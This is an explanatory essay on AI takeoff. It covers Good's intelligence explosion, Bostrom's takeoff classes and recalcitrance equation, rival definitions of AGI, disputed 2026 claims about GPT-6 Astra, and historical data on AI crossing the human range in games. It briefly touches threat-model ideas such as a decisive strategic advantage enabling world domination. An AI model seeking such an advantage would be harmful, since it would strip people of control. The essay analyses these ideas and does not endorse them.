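# Where AI takeoff starts and ends: human-level AI, superintelligence, self-improvement and decisive strategic advantage

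## What is an AI takeoff, and where does it start and end?

An AI takeoff is the passage from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to artificial intelligence far beyond it. Writers on the subject have not agreed on where it begins or ends. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on an online forum that has hosted much of the debate, starts the process at "a certain threshold of capability", often human level, and ends it when the system is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. A system could meet one of these last two conditions without the other. For example, it might outthink everybody and still control very little. People sometimes disagree about whether a takeoff will be fast or slow only because they are using different start and end points.

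### Good's argument

The idea of an AI takeoff is older than the term. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

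Good also thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a man could, at double the cost, build an ultraintelligent one. He was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody had any reason to build a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would not be worth its cost. If he was right about the doubling, human level and ultraintelligence are so close together that it hardly matters which one is chosen as the starting point. But the doubling was a guess, as was his prediction that somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

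Good's own starting point changed over time. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, held that a machine would go from inferior to superior to a man when it could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. By 1965 he required the machine to beat everyone at everything intellectual, which is far more than the argument needs, since a machine that was superb at designing machines would be enough even if it were hopeless at poetry.

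The argument doesn't show how quickly machines would improve, because it doesn't settle whether each improvement will be harder to find than the last. It also compares the machine with a single person, whereas large teams design machines, drawing on civilisation's accumulated knowledge. A machine could be cleverer than any one engineer and still add little to what the engineers achieve together.

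### Bostrom's diagram

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up both matters in his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). He drew a diagram with time along the bottom and the ability of the most advanced AI system up the side. A curve climbs through four marks:

- The human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries, and takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches it.
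- The crossover is the point after which the system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work and no longer from the work of others.
- The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity.
- Strong superintelligence is a level vastly greater than that combined ability, and takeoff ends when the system attains it (other writers use the phrase for a mind better in kind than a human one).

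The diagram separates the question of how long it will be until takeoff begins from the question of how long takeoff lasts, which people often confuse. Somebody can consistently hold that human-level AI is a century away and that takeoff will then last an afternoon. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, treats the curve's shape as probably an example and not a prediction.

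Bostrom had earlier used a less demanding endpoint. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, Bostrom (2009) defined superintelligence as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. That definition compares the machine with individuals, while the 2014 diagram sets a much higher bar, requiring it to far surpass all of humanity working together. A system could meet the 2009 definition for some time before it met the later one.

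A single vertical axis also hides a difficulty in defining where takeoff starts. Machines do not acquire mental skills in the same proportions as people. An earlier instalment of the *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes points out that the first machine to match people at every skill would in practice be much better than people at many of them.

### How long is fast?

Bostrom sorted takeoffs into three classes by the time between the human baseline and strong superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Nobody has time to deliberate, and the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, long enough to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another.

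These classes are looser than they look. Weeks fall between fast and moderate, and in the next chapter of the book Bostrom counts them as fast. Other writers cut the scale elsewhere. LessWrong has two classes, a "hard" takeoff of minutes, days or months and a "soft" one of years or decades, so the same event can get quite different labels:

| Time from start to end | Bostrom | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
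| Minutes to days | fast | hard |
| Months | moderate | hard |
| Years | moderate | soft |
| Decades | slow | soft |
| Centuries | slow | no class given |

A takeoff of six months is "hard" in one vocabulary and "moderate" in the other, and a takeoff of three years is "moderate" in the first and "soft" in the second. The labels differ even when the start and end points are the same.

Historical precedent supports a slow takeoff. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and Bostrom conceded that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent outside myth and religion. He still thought both were more likely than a slow one, for reasons he based on an equation.

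### The equation

Bostrom wrote the pace of a takeoff as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It includes work by the project's own staff, outside work that the project benefits from, and whatever the system does to improve itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. The rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so if optimization power grows tenfold while recalcitrance triples, the system improves a little over three times as fast.

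The equation predicts nothing by itself. Bostrom called it qualitative, since nobody has said how to measure any of its three quantities, and Grace notes that it is true by definition. Bostrom's argument depends on what he expected of optimization power and recalcitrance once a machine reaches human level.

He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. A project with a working human-level system could buy more computers and run more copies. The system could also read existing human writing and gain centuries of knowledge in weeks. Recalcitrance might also fall if a single missing idea had been holding everything else back. He expected optimization power to rise, first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the system would do a growing share of the work.

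The book gives a numerical example, which Bostrom intended only as an illustration. It assumes that a constant outside effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months, and that the system becomes easier to improve in proportion to its ability. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as everyone else combined, so total effort has doubled. If the pattern continues, the next doubling of ability takes 7.5 months. Ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months of the crossover and mathematically becomes infinite at 18 months, though physical limits would stop the growth well before then.

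Even here, the choice of start greatly affects the takeoff's measured length. If the human baseline were three doublings below the crossover, those doublings would add 54 months, so the takeoff would last about six years measured from the human baseline, compared with a year and a half from the crossover.

The case for falling recalcitrance is not very convincing, judging by the discussion beneath Grace's notes. One participant asks why a machine that can read at enormous speed would reach human level without already having read most of the internet. Developers take such easy gains first. That is roughly what happened with large language models, which were trained on much of the public internet while they were still plainly worse than an adult at most reasoning. Hardware is less clear, because a developer with a human-level system could still pay to run more copies of it.

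The other half of the case has problems too. Grace set out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps, added the assumptions it seemed to need, and said she did not think it held. The most controversial step, in her view, was the one from rapid progress at human level to explosive growth or an early crossover. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that faster thinking would soon have to wait for slower processes, such as experiments.

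Grace also looked for evidence that a surge of money and attention speeds up a technology, and picked renewable energy before she knew the results. Public funding rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found bore surprisingly little relation to it, and some were almost straight lines. This is only one case, and she did not claim to have studied it closely, but it is some evidence against the view that the first human-level machine would speed up progress by setting off a rush of investment.

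### Fixed and moving baselines

Bostrom fixed both of his baselines at 2014 levels. The machine first has to match a representative adult of that year who has that year's tools, and later all of humanity as it was then. Because the baselines don't move, anyone can compare two AI systems built ten years apart, and people can't postpone the takeoff by improving themselves.

Unlike strong superintelligence, the crossover can move, because it depends on how much everyone else contributes to the system's improvement. If better tools make human researchers more productive, the system must do more before its own contribution exceeds theirs. A commenter in the reading-group discussion concluded that, because the crossover moves up while strong superintelligence stays fixed, an AI could in principle reach the end of the takeoff before the crossover.

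In an example with invented numbers, humanity's combined ability in 2014 is 1 and strong superintelligence starts at 10. (Bostrom said only "vastly greater", so any figure is arbitrary.) Against the researchers of 2014, a system reaches the crossover at an ability of 0.5, and the marks come in the order of the diagram. If the researchers had tools that multiplied their contribution by thirty, the crossover would rise to 15, assuming that the system's contribution grows in proportion to its ability. A system at 12 would then have completed its takeoff by Bostrom's definition, though people and their tools would still do most of the work of improving it.

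Those tools would themselves be largely AI. For any one project, rival AI systems are part of the outside world, and if they all improve together, perhaps no single system ever does most of the work of improving itself. The order of the marks in the diagram therefore depends on one system pulling ahead while the world around it changes little.

A reply in the same discussion proposes that all the baselines should rise with the technology of the day. This is reasonable if the aim is to know whether people can still hold their own against an advanced AI, since they will have whatever tools exist at the time. But if the human baseline includes an adult equipped with the latest AI, every improvement in AI also raises the standard that AI has to meet, and the start of the takeoff may keep moving later however capable AI becomes. A fixed baseline is better for measuring how far AI has come. With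 either kind of baseline, a forecast that gives a date for "human level" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the human has an AI assistant.

### Other places to put the marks

Takeoff can be measured between points other than Bostrom's two. Human-level AI is the usual start, but the term is vague unless it specifies which humans and which tasks. Superintelligence, the usual end, has strong forms and a weak form, which is a humanlike mind that runs much faster than a brain. Some writers care most about seed AI, which Bostrom described in 2009 as an advanced and easily modified machine that uses its intelligence to make a smarter version of itself. Others define the points by power instead of ability, using what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for complete world domination. Economic measures track AI's effects, such as a jump in the growth of world output.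 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has proposed self-sufficient AI, meaning systems and machinery that could keep reproducing if every human died.

The best threshold depends on what it is for. Forecasters need an event that outsiders can recognise and date, or nobody can score the forecast. A warning has to come while people can still act on it. Strong superintelligence is useless for this, because in Bostrom's fast scenario it may be too late to act before anyone notices anything unusual. Legislators need a test that a regulator can apply to a particular system and defend in court. Theorists can use a threshold that is hard to observe, such as the crossover, provided that something about the growth changes there. Bostrom allowed that a system may cross over gradually, with no sharply defined moment, as it overtakes the outside researchers at one development task after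 another.

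## What counts as human-level AI?

Human-level AI is the usual starting point for a takeoff. A definition of it has to specify which people the machine must match, at which tasks, and under what conditions. Most definitions specify one or two of these and leave out the rest. The conditions include cost, speed, how long a task can run and how much help the machine gets.

It matters which people an AI is compared with, because typical adults are bad at most jobs. Few could draft a will or set a broken leg. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, calls an AI human-level if it can solve most of the cognitive problems that an average human can solve. An AI could meet that definition and still be of no use to a law firm. Matching a professional is a much higher standard. Matching the best expert in each field is higher still, and no actual person can do it.

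Definitions differ even more over tasks. The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests, including understanding a film, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines and cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen. Of these three, only cooking needs a body. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would give a machine $100,000 and see whether it could turn that into $1 million over several months. The task is long and realistic, but it rewards only profit.

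The terms on which machines are compared with people, such as cost, task length and tools, get the least attention. Cost matters because a machine that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's pay would replace few accountants. Task length matters too, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo grades machines by how long the tasks they can do would take a person. As AISafety.info explains his scale, a "1-second AGI" can do most of what people do in a second, such as recognising objects in a picture, while a "1-month AGI" can do things like develop a new app. The comparison should also allow people their usual tools. Morris and colleagues note that we would learn little from comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids, since real drivers have them.

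### The main definitions

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) goes back to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. His definition, quoted by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, is AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition covers a broad range of practical tasks, but its comparison with the brain is weak, because language models have succeeded without learning as people do, and Morris and colleagues conclude that a machine need not work like a brain to count as AGI.

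OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that it depends on what a machine does, regardless of how it works. But the charter doesn't specify which humans, and "most" could mean most tasks, most jobs or most wages. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also worry that only systems in use could meet a test based on economic value, so a machine able to do the work might fail because the law or public opinion kept it out. Economically valuable work seems to include physical work such as plumbing, but they took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company didn't mean to include it.

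AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the field's future, uses two stricter definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, respondents ignore any inherent advantage of being human, such as eligibility for jury service, and judge what is feasible, whether or not it has been adopted. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the surveyed researchers expected full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence, so it is doubtful that they took "every task" literally.

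Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not required. Autonomy has a separate scale because a developer could build an AGI and choose to use it only as a tool.

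Morris and colleagues put the definition in OpenAI's charter at about the Exceptional level and most of the other definitions at Competent, so two people who disagree about whether AGI is near may have different levels in mind. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging and thought that no public system was Competent.

They did not produce a test, though, or specify which tasks count and how many a system must pass. They expected the required proportion to be very high but below 100%, because people don't perform consistently at everything either. Google DeepMind returned to the problem in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says the field still lacks an empirical basis for measuring progress, and proposes a list of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

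METR's own working definition of AGI is stricter than Competent AGI. It requires a system to automate nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. The length of the projects matters because a system can do very well on short tasks and still fail at long ones.

### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The paper draws on the tests that psychologists give to people. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

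The list has ten abilities, each worth ten points:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A total of 100 counts as AGI. Each ability is split into narrower ones, each worth some of its points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth ten: four for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what somebody else knows or believes, one for planning and one for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored seven, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation. The questions in the paper are only examples. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, and two graders may reach different totals.

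GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. It seems to be the latest model with a published score. When the paper came out in October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year.

The equal weights are open to criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It earns nine points for speed, though it is hard to call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

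The weights affect partial scores but not the definition of AGI, because a system needs full marks in all ten abilities to reach 100. GPT-5's score of 57 doesn't mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI in time or difficulty, since the missing points may be much harder to get than the ones it already had.

The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. One sample question is to find the constant that makes a certain integral equal to 1, which many graduates couldn't do.

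### One machine, several verdicts

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Which people | Which tasks | On what terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | unspecified | nearly any industrial or military work that needs intelligence | rivals the brain in complexity and speed |
| OpenAI's charter | unspecified | most economically valuable work | highly autonomous |
| High-level machine intelligence | human workers | every task | unaided, better and cheaper |
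| Full automation of labor | human workers | every occupation | unaided, better and cheaper |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | median skilled adult | most cognitive tasks, including learning | ability only; autonomy separate |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | highly proficient, well-educated adult | ten cognitive abilities | speed counts, cost doesn't |
| METR | experts | vast majority of non-physical work | includes projects lasting months |

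An invented machine shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that it performs as follows on ten tasks, where each figure is its percentile among adults who have the relevant skill:

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 99 |
| Write and debug a program | 99 |
| Translate a contract | 95 |
| Summarise the case law on a question | 95 |
| Diagnose an illness from written notes | 92 |
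| Answer a customer's complaint | 70 |
| Interpret a chart | 55 |
| Run a six-month project | 20 |
| Use in June what a colleague taught it in January | 1 |
| Cook dinner in a stranger's kitchen | 0 |

The machine is human-level by AISafety.info's definition, because it can solve most of the cognitive problems an average person can. It is harder to decide whether it is a Competent AGI. It reaches the 50th percentile on seven of the nine cognitive tasks, or 78%, which is enough if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine tenths. It may not qualify under either reading, because Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, and this machine forgets what people teach it.

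The answer is also unclear under OpenAI's charter. The machine beats the median worker at seven tasks out of ten, but it would still fall short on most economically valuable work if most of the world's wages went to people who run projects, learn on the job or work with their hands. It would also be hard to call the machine highly autonomous if it can't manage a long project.

It fails the other tests more clearly. If the level of METR's experts means the 90th percentile, it reaches that level on only five of the nine cognitive tasks. It also can't do the long project. Without memory storage, it can't score more than 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. It meets neither of the AI Impacts definitions because it can't cook.

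Now suppose its developer fixes its memory, which raises its performance on both the six-month project and the January lesson to the 60th percentile. The machine is now a Competent AGI on any reading of "most", and it might score 100 under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. It still isn't an AGI by METR's definition, and it won't be high-level machine intelligence until it can cook more cheaply than a human cook. If running it cost more than hiring people, it would fail the AI Impacts definitions even with a perfect record on all ten tasks, but its status under the definitions that ignore cost wouldn't change.

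### Uneven abilities

The hypothetical machine has uneven abilities because real AI systems do. The first machine to match people at every skill would already be much better than them at many, because its other abilities could keep improving while its weakest one caught up. AISafety.info expects such a machine to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, as AISafety.info quotes it, requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows exceptions, so a machine with one lasting weakness could become superintelligent before it was "human-level at everything". In that case, a takeoff measured from human-level AI to superintelligence would have its end point before its starting point.

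A toy model supports the basic argument. In the model, ten abilities each double every year and reach the human level one at a time, a year apart, starting in year 0. Six of the ten have reached it by year 5, so the machine is human-level at most things. It becomes human-level at everything in year 9, when its best ability is 512 times the human level.

Uneven progress alone is not enough for superintelligence to come before human-level AI. At least one ability has to lag far behind all the others. Suppose "greatly exceeds" means ten times the human level and "virtually all" means nine abilities out of ten. The ninth ability reaches the human level in year 8 and needs about another 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so superintelligence arrives a little after year 11, about two years after the machine becomes human-level at everything. If the tenth ability instead reached the human level in year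 15, superintelligence would come first by almost four years.

Long-term memory storage looks like a candidate. GPT-4 scored zero on four of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Two years later GPT-5 had improved on three of these, scoring seven for reasoning, six for auditory processing and four for visual processing, but it still scored zero for memory storage. The gap between the best and worst abilities had widened from eight points to ten. The scale stops at ten, so it understates the gap. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, and according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), OpenAI reported a year later that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. That test is a set of research-level problems, and a well-educated adult would probably solve none of them.

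Still, memory probably can't lag behind the other abilities in the way the reversal requires. The toy model treats abilities as independent, but Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they are not. Serious work in most fields takes weeks or months and builds on what the worker has learned so far. A machine that couldn't learn from experience would have trouble greatly exceeding the best scientists or managers, so its poor memory would hold back its other abilities too. Developers can work around the problem by giving the model a very long text to read at the start of each task, or a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

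Physical skills are a better candidate. Morris and colleagues observe that they lag behind cognitive ones, and a machine could design a new drug without being able to make an omelette. Under definitions that include every physical task, such as the two from AI Impacts, human-level AI could quite plausibly arrive after some forms of superintelligence. The case for that order is much weaker under purely cognitive definitions.

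The argument has two other limits. Some abilities, such as spelling, have a ceiling, so no system can become vastly superhuman at them. Developers also have a strong reason to work first on a weakness that is all that stops a system from doing valuable work, and fixing it would make the system's abilities more even.

Another way to deal with unevenness is to give up matching people task by task. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conceives of progress as an increase in an agent's Legg-Hutter score, its expected performance over all computable tasks or some other very broad set. In the original version of this measure, simpler tasks get more weight:

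Score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−complexity of the task) × expected performance on the task

The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that describes it. People have no special place on this scale, and a machine could get the same score as a person without matching that person at any particular task. This measure avoids the argument over which human tasks to include, but nobody can compute the score exactly. An employer or a government also couldn't use it to work out whether the machine could do anyone's job.

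### Has anyone built it?

Some people have thought so for years. Morris and colleagues discuss a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, which argued that the language models of the time were already AGIs because they could discuss almost any topic, work in several languages and pick up a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough if the answers are often wrong. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time", a remark quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

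Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, basically was AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because the model couldn't yet do some useful cognitive work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She wrote that AI agents beat human experts at many one-off tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects, because they lagged behind people in on-the-job learning and flexible long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same weakness in GPT-5. Cotra didn't think the label was worth arguing about much, and she proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone.

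Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said in the first half of the year that AGI had arrived, but he was using a low standard. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reported that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious at that point, saying he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought it would still be "jagged", or uneven.

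Brockman went further on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. He told reporters that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that he said this was his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Huang declared that AGI had arrived and mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim.

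The most striking evidence for it comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9%. According to Live Science, it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, compares the demands of the games to those of real-world tasks in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which is about earlier models.

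Astra got that score with a "harness" (the software that connects the model to the game) that could preserve the model's internal state and manage its context in a way that suited it. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is meant to test all models on the same terms, it scored 62.7%. Diario TI reports that ARC Prize considers both figures correct but says they measure different things. The 37-point gap matters for the definition of AGI because it shows how much a score can depend on whether "the AI" means the model alone or the model together with software that makes up for its weaknesses. Customers buy the whole system, so it is fair to count the software when judging what the system can do, but a harness built around one model makes it harder to compare that model with others.

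ARC Prize itself doesn't accept the result as proof of AGI. Unlike the real world, the games are closed and deterministic, with fixed goals. This is a good reason not to treat the score as sufficient evidence of AGI, but it doesn't show that Astra would do badly outside the games.

Marcus (2026) made a similar point on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had championed for years. But he asked how robust the ability was, and suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

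Marcus was more specific in his reply to Huang. He objected that Huang had offered no definition, which Expansión confirms, and argued that Astra fell short of the usual ones. He estimated that it might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Diario TI notes that these criteria are a proposal, not an accepted standard. Still, Marcus has a better claim than Huang to be applying a definition that others share, because he co-authored *A Definition of AGI*.

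Whether human-level AI already exists depends on the definition. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI has existed since 2023. Astra may well be a Competent AGI, but nobody can establish that without an agreed set of tasks, and high scores on mathematics and puzzles don't replace the missing evidence on long projects and learning. Cotra's evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because she was writing eight months before Astra came out. High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor clearly don't exist yet, since no AI system can do every physical task better and more cheaply than people.

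### The contract that depended on AGI

Until recently, the definition of AGI also had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, its cloud provider and a major shareholder. Under their original agreement, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that the two companies had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate that much profit too.

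The companies weakened the clause in October 2025, when Microsoft secured its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. They removed it on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented the new agreement as a way to make the partnership simpler and more predictable. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published, its licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

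The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone. Exame reports that the new deal also removes the independent panel that would have ruled on whether AGI had arrived, and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce it. Brockman's claim about Astra four months later had no effect on Microsoft's licence or on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

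## Does anything change sharply once AI passes the human range?

Human level might be a real turning point in a takeoff, or just a point on a curve that people notice because it is their own level. AI might go from the ability of an ordinary person to that of a genius with almost no time in between. It might also reach a threshold near human level and suddenly become far more powerful. The evidence for these two claims is different.

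### The village idiot and Einstein

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known source of the first claim. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. On Yudkowsky's scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, and the line continues far to the right. He argues that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain design differs much more from both.

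The essay is about the distance between minds, but others have drawn a conclusion about speed from it. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes this conclusion. On this view, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

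The gap looks much wider when measured by what people achieve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. It also cites a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* adds that at many tasks the median practitioner is closer to a beginner than to the best.

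Neither kind of distance shows how much work an engineer would need to do to cross it. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, however hard the machine was to design. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability even if the human brain were very hard to improve. A brain-dead person can have much the same brain architecture as a healthy person, but we wouldn't infer that an AI as capable as a brain-dead person was close to matching a healthy one.

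Yudkowsky's scale also assumes that all minds fit on a single line, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions. If they don't, no single quantity called intelligence could grow exponentially. Timing AI's progress on one task at a time avoids this problem, though the results apply only to those tasks.

### How long the crossing took

In a series that includes *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts estimated how long machines took to cross the human range:

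| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | above the best human | about 49 |
| Draughts | beginner | above the best human | about 38 |
| Go | beginner | above the best human | over 30 |
| StarCraft | untrained player | high professional | about 21 |
| Labelling pictures | untrained person | trained person | 3 |

Chess has the most useful records, although it's uncertain when programs entered the human range. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a 1957 program an Elo rating (the usual measure of chess strength) of about 800, a beginner's rating, but AI Impacts couldn't find his source. Programs passed the top of the human range in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating up to 2020. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall.

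By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. On these figures, programs gained about 43 points a year inside the human range and about 47 a year in the 14 years after they left it. The small difference means little because the ratings come from different pools of players, so overtaking the best human made no obvious difference to the pace.

Go programs took about three decades to get from beginner to professional level and about two years to pass all the professionals, so AI's crossing of the human range looks slow or sudden depending on where you start counting. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, found that programs were already better than beginners by 1987 and dated superhuman play to 2017. Slate Star Codex notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. The following March, AlphaGo beat the 18-time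 world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

AI crossed the human range quickly in picture labelling. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that allows five guesses at what each picture shows. It sets the bottom of the human range at 81% correct, the median score of five people (the researchers and a few friends), and the top at 94.9%, the score of a trained annotator. Hardly anyone takes up picture labelling as seriously as chess, so the best possible human might do much better, which would make the human range wider and the crossing longer.

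The other figures have weaknesses too. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) stops at professional level, and its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia articles that disagree in places. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, developers have tested programs for some tasks only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginner level.

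The choice of tasks may matter more than any of this. Most of the tasks are games, and a commenter on Alexander's post observes that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. The sample may therefore be missing tasks at which computers went almost straight from useless to unbeatable.

Still, the measurements are strong evidence against a general rule that AI crosses the human range in days. Alexander suggests that a machine can stay in the range for years because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars in 2017, for example, had excellent reflexes but trouble with ice. He also considers that the human range may really be enormous. If so, AI improving at a steady pace would take a long time to cross it, but evolution would have produced a huge increase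 in intelligence quite quickly. That suggests intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

### ARC-AGI-2

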